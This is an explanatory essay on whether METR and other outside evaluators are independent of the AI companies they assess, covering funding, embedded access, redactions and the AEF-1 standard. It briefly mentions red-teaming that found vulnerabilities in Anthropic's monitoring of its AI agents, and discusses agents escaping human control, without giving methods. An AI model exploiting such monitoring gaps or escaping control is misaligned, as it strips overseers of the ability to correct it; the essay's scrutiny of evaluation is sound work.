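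Benton's warning was almost as severe as Coxon's, but his proposals were milder. He wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report safety incidents and near-misses, meet minimum safety standards and let outsiders check that they did. He thought that merely keeping progress from accelerating could be a win. He added that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would risk breaking competition law, so they would need legal protection.

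Benton was better placed than Coxon to judge Anthropic's safety work because he had been doing it. But his new job at METR gives him a more obvious interest in his proposals. If governments required independent assessments, demand for METR's work would probably grow, much as SB 1047 might have created customers for Gray Swan. Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, while Benton would presumably receive only a salary from a nonprofit. Benton named METR in his second sentence, so readers could take the connection into account from the start. He did not mention whether he still owned Anthropic shares.

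Benton wrote that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot check this claim without knowing how often Anthropic's models have come close to causing such an incident. Benton proposed requiring companies to report near-misses, which would give outsiders that information.

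## The independence of METR and other outside assessors of AI companies

If governments or AI companies agree to outside checks on the companies' safety, safety researchers will probably do much of the checking. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the Berkeley nonprofit that Joe Benton joined, is the best-known candidate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "such as METR" the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

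METR also advises governments on what the checks should involve. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about AI agents that get out of control, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cited METR's experience when backing draft European rules on evaluating models. The draft would let evaluators inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and give them any access the developer's own staff have.

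METR could help design a system that creates permanent work for METR. Accountants are in the same position when they advise on accounting rules, and few others know enough to do so. But METR's stake in the outcome gives legislators a reason to ask how independent it is, both from the companies it assesses and from the movement that wants them assessed.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun working inside the company. Anthropic gives the six-member team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Team members can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

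METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. As Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the company can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information it had to remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

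These terms are much better than METR's early ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has never taken money from an AI company and refuses donations from employees of leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for use of their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell and that METR's free ones are worth millions of dollars. Tokens are a weaker incentive than cash because METR cannot spend them on salaries, but they save it money it would otherwise have to raise, and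 a company could stop supplying them.

Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to have expertise and independence. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence but less well on operational independence, because it works in Anthropic's offices, on the company's laptops and with its permission. Any inspector needs access to the place being inspected, but METR's case differs because Anthropic can withdraw that access.

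### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic had chosen its first embedded evaluator a month earlier. On 18 September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

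Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. When it announced this, Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet. That admission was honest, and critics can quote it against the arrangement, but it does not make Accenture any more independent.

Accenture also has its own business reasons to want the public to trust Claude, because it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its evaluators might be excellent and report every fault they find, but if Accenture and METR both called a model safe, METR's opinion would deserve more weight because METR has less to lose financially by disagreeing with Anthropic.

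Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes an AI Assessment Fund that the leading AI companies would all pay into, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. No single company could then punish an evaluator by refusing to pay. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, the evaluators would still have reason to avoid offending the industry as a whole.

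### Friends, shared offices and new jobs

METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works in Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges praised METR's candour but concluded that the organisation was "not meaningfully independent". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges replied that METR's staff would mostly be spending the day with their friends or their boss's friends.

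Friendship is hard to assess as a source of bias because outsiders cannot see or measure it. A METR researcher who thinks a friend's safety report at Anthropic is careless may find it unpleasant to say so. But the researcher may also learn things from that friend over lunch that a stranger would not. METR could reduce the risk of bias by not assigning people to assess close friends' work, but its staff is too small to do this often.

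People also move between METR and the companies. Benton came from Anthropic, and the economist Tom Cunningham came from OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on a forum that METR needs staff who understand current safety research and must compete with AI companies to hire them. A rule barring everyone who had worked for an AI company, or might later, would exclude many of the people able to do the job.

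METR is also very small for the role that Amodei proposed. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and SE Gyges doubts that more than a fraction of METR's staff evaluate models. The team that assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026 amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team of that size can answer one question well but could not watch everything Anthropic does. More money may help, since METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

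### Donors with stakes in AI companies

The most serious-sounding charge concerns METR's donors. Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation in a post on X, writing that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares and was the main funder of the network to which METR belongs. On his account, METR has to avoid harming Anthropic because its own funding would otherwise collapse.

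The payroll claim is false, because METR takes no money from Anthropic. The $7.7 billion figure is a plausible estimate. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025, so the $500 million stake that the couple had reportedly just moved into a nonprofit was about 0.8% of the company. The same share would be worth $7.7 billion if Anthropic were worth about $950 billion, and SE Gyges called it a trillion-dollar business in the same week as Bass's post. A foundation's tax return lists the value of its investments at the end of the year, so the 2025 return can show whether Good Ventures held the shares, but not what they were worth in September 2026.

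It is less clear how much of this money reaches METR. METR's website does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its donors. The donors it does name include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and most of them have no obvious reason to protect Anthropic. SE Gyges traced an indirect route. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR split from in 2023, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspected that everyone had expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admitted having no proof. If that grant was part of the $71 million, it made up about a seventh.

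METR's own list contains two closer links that Bass did not mention. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gives money. The other is a group of individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold in 2024. These donors, or their employer, may gain if Anthropic does well. METR could say what fraction of its income comes from people or firms known to hold shares in the companies it assesses.

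Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that employees of Anthropic supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI another 6%, all as donations without conditions. METR would have refused this money. Transluce has done no paid evaluations, and its policy forbids funders any editorial control. Still, a harsh report on Anthropic could annoy the people who provided almost a third of Transluce's income. Transluce also counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they gave, so someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with $50 million in shares would not count.

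The United Nations has faced a similar complaint about its scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025 to review evidence for governments. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, Byline Times, 25 September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. This acknowledgement does not mean that the panel's findings were wrong.

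Ties to AI companies do less damage to the credibility of a panel that reviews published research than to that of an evaluator that sees secret data, because a government that doubts the panel can read the studies it cites. A panel of 40 can also have members without ties write the passages about particular companies, which is harder for a team of six.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

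Several of METR's reports have criticized Anthropic, which suggests that METR is willing to risk offending the company. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

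On 5 November METR published two more documents, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

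The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

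The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about wording. Anthropic's public report acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than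 "less than two". The public sentence was true of that indicator, but it understated both the acceleration and the uncertainty. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known this without an evaluator who could read both versions.

These findings do not prove that METR is disinterested. METR exists because its founders and donors think that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a finding that AI is improving faster than a company admitted supports its mission and the demand for its work. Even donors who own Anthropic shares might welcome the news that the company is improving its models twice as fast. The May review and the vulnerabilities are better evidence of independence from Anthropic, because they only made the company's safety work look weaker. METR's agreement that the risk in July was low is good evidence that it does not always choose the more alarming answer.

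### What METR left out

Readers cannot check much of METR's November assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable aim if rapid progress is dangerous, and it also protects Anthropic's business. METR disclosed the redactions, published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

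Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although its October announcement suggested it could redact only a few narrow categories. This may be because the work began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

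Redactions probably somewhat reduce public trust in an evaluator, even if the evaluator agrees with them, judging by how respondents to Barrios and colleagues' survey reacted to companies' rights of review. METR reduces this problem by saying when something is missing. A second evaluator, or a government body that could read the unredacted version, would reduce it further.

An evaluator may also hold back criticism without a company asking it to. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered several companies, that it had made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies". It stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer rules on what evaluators and the public should be told. A reader commenting on the report said that, according to one of its footnotes, companies could leave the project silently at any time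 and METR had avoided unflattering claims to protect its working relationships.

This is stronger evidence of company influence than anything the critics found about donors. Legislators and customers would find it useful to know which company was least careful, but METR chose not to make that comparison easy. It may have been right to accept the limit, because the likely alternative was no report. But a regulator that relied on METR would get only the information that companies were willing to have reported.

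### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to write their own rules on independence. METR, Transluce and ten other organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It requires each evaluator to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation. The forum also said in a 2026 open letter that AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

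Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the research on company ties in social media studies, questioned whether the forum's own members qualify. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which he posted on 28 November, described a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. One of his examples was Page Hedley, head of the evaluator Guidelight, who had previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a funder whose pooled funds also support METR. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he posted *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which listed what he saw as loopholes in AEF-1.

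| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | Bak-Coleman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Stating whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Misses people who recently left, past consultants and people with a job offer |
| Ownership | No control of the evaluator by the developer; disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator | Does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator |
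| Family | Covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant | Too lenient towards other relatives, friends and colleagues |
| Future access | No rule | An evaluator may go easy on a company in order to be invited back |
| Donors | No duty to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies | A donor who would gain from a good result can fund the evaluator without readers knowing |

His objection about employment is the best supported. METR's assessment of Anthropic included one evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so the answer was "No". Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Soon after leaving OpenAI, Cunningham worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered the company, and the report's checklist does not mention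 his earlier job there. Medical and scientific journals avoid this gap by asking authors about recent years, which for *PNAS* means the previous 48 months.

The public knows about the job talks because METR disclosed them in its own report. Either AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts or METR's own policy therefore brought out what the checklist missed. Neither seems to have worked in Cunningham's case. The forum could catch all three cases by adding one question about the past four years and any current job talks.

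Bak-Coleman's ownership example was Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic kept its shares, OpenAI's main competitor partly owns OpenAI's assessor. Bak-Coleman said that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI presumably knew about the investment when it chose the company. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

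He used an invented case to illustrate the gap on family ties. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. No specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this. The case is far-fetched, but Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president shows that family ties do connect safety funders with AI companies. METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and his former organisation funded the group that METR came from.

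Some of his other complaints are weaker. He objected that AEF-1 runs to 19 pages and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work, but a standard like that can still cover the right questions. He also compared the evaluators to oil-funded groups called "Cleaner Futures", which may make readers suspicious but is not evidence about what METR does.

Bak-Coleman also has a stake in the argument. He studies industry influence for a living and described claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he probably had little sympathy for METR's mission before he began. But he links his main examples to public pages. The forum does not appear to have answered his second post publicly.

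### How financial auditors and bank examiners compare

Every company listed on a US stock exchange must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts. The firm is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. METR's policy contains a similar test, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict. The main difference is that METR applies the test to itself, while auditors also have detailed rules and a regulator that enforces them.

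| | Auditor of a listed US company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company pays, but independent directors choose the auditor and set the fee | Donors pay, and Anthropic supplies free tokens |
| Team member discussing a job with the company | Must report the talks and leave the audit | Took part in one assessment, and METR disclosed it |
| End of the arrangement | The company must find another auditor and report the change publicly | Anthropic can withdraw access |
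| Supervision | A public board inspects audit firms and can fine them | No regulator |

The audit rules also prohibit members of the audit team, their spouses and their dependants from owning any shares in the company. They cover the jobs of some parents and siblings, and they bar former employees of the company from auditing a period in which they worked there. By that standard, Benton could not assess Anthropic's work from before late August 2026. The rules do not list friendships or past romances, so SE Gyges probably overstated how clearly they would disqualify METR. An auditor with many close friends in the company's management would still have trouble passing the general test.

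Accenture would do worse than METR under these rules. They prohibit most joint business between an auditor and the company it audits, so a shared investment of $2 billion would probably violate them. They also limit the consulting that an auditor can sell to that company. Congress tightened these limits after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other services.

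Anthropic and Amodei prefer to compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they watch. But bank supervisors work for the government, can order a bank to change what it does, and can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, while METR can only publish. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year after leaving government before taking a job at a bank they examined, whereas METR's staff can apparently join Anthropic without waiting.

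Industry can fund an inspector without making it dependent, as bank supervision shows. The main regulator of US national banks gets most of its income from fees that the banks must pay by law. A bank that dislikes its examiner cannot stop paying or choose another one. A compulsory fee on AI companies, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would solve more of METR's problems than even full disclosure of conflicts of interest, because it would remove both the dependence on donors and the fear of losing access.

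Independence would still not be enough without agreed methods. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, and nothing comparable exists for the risk that AI escapes human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worried that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because companies do not yet make standard claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. METR would benefit from a law requiring audits, so her doubts are more persuasive than the same doubts from a company that wants to avoid audits.
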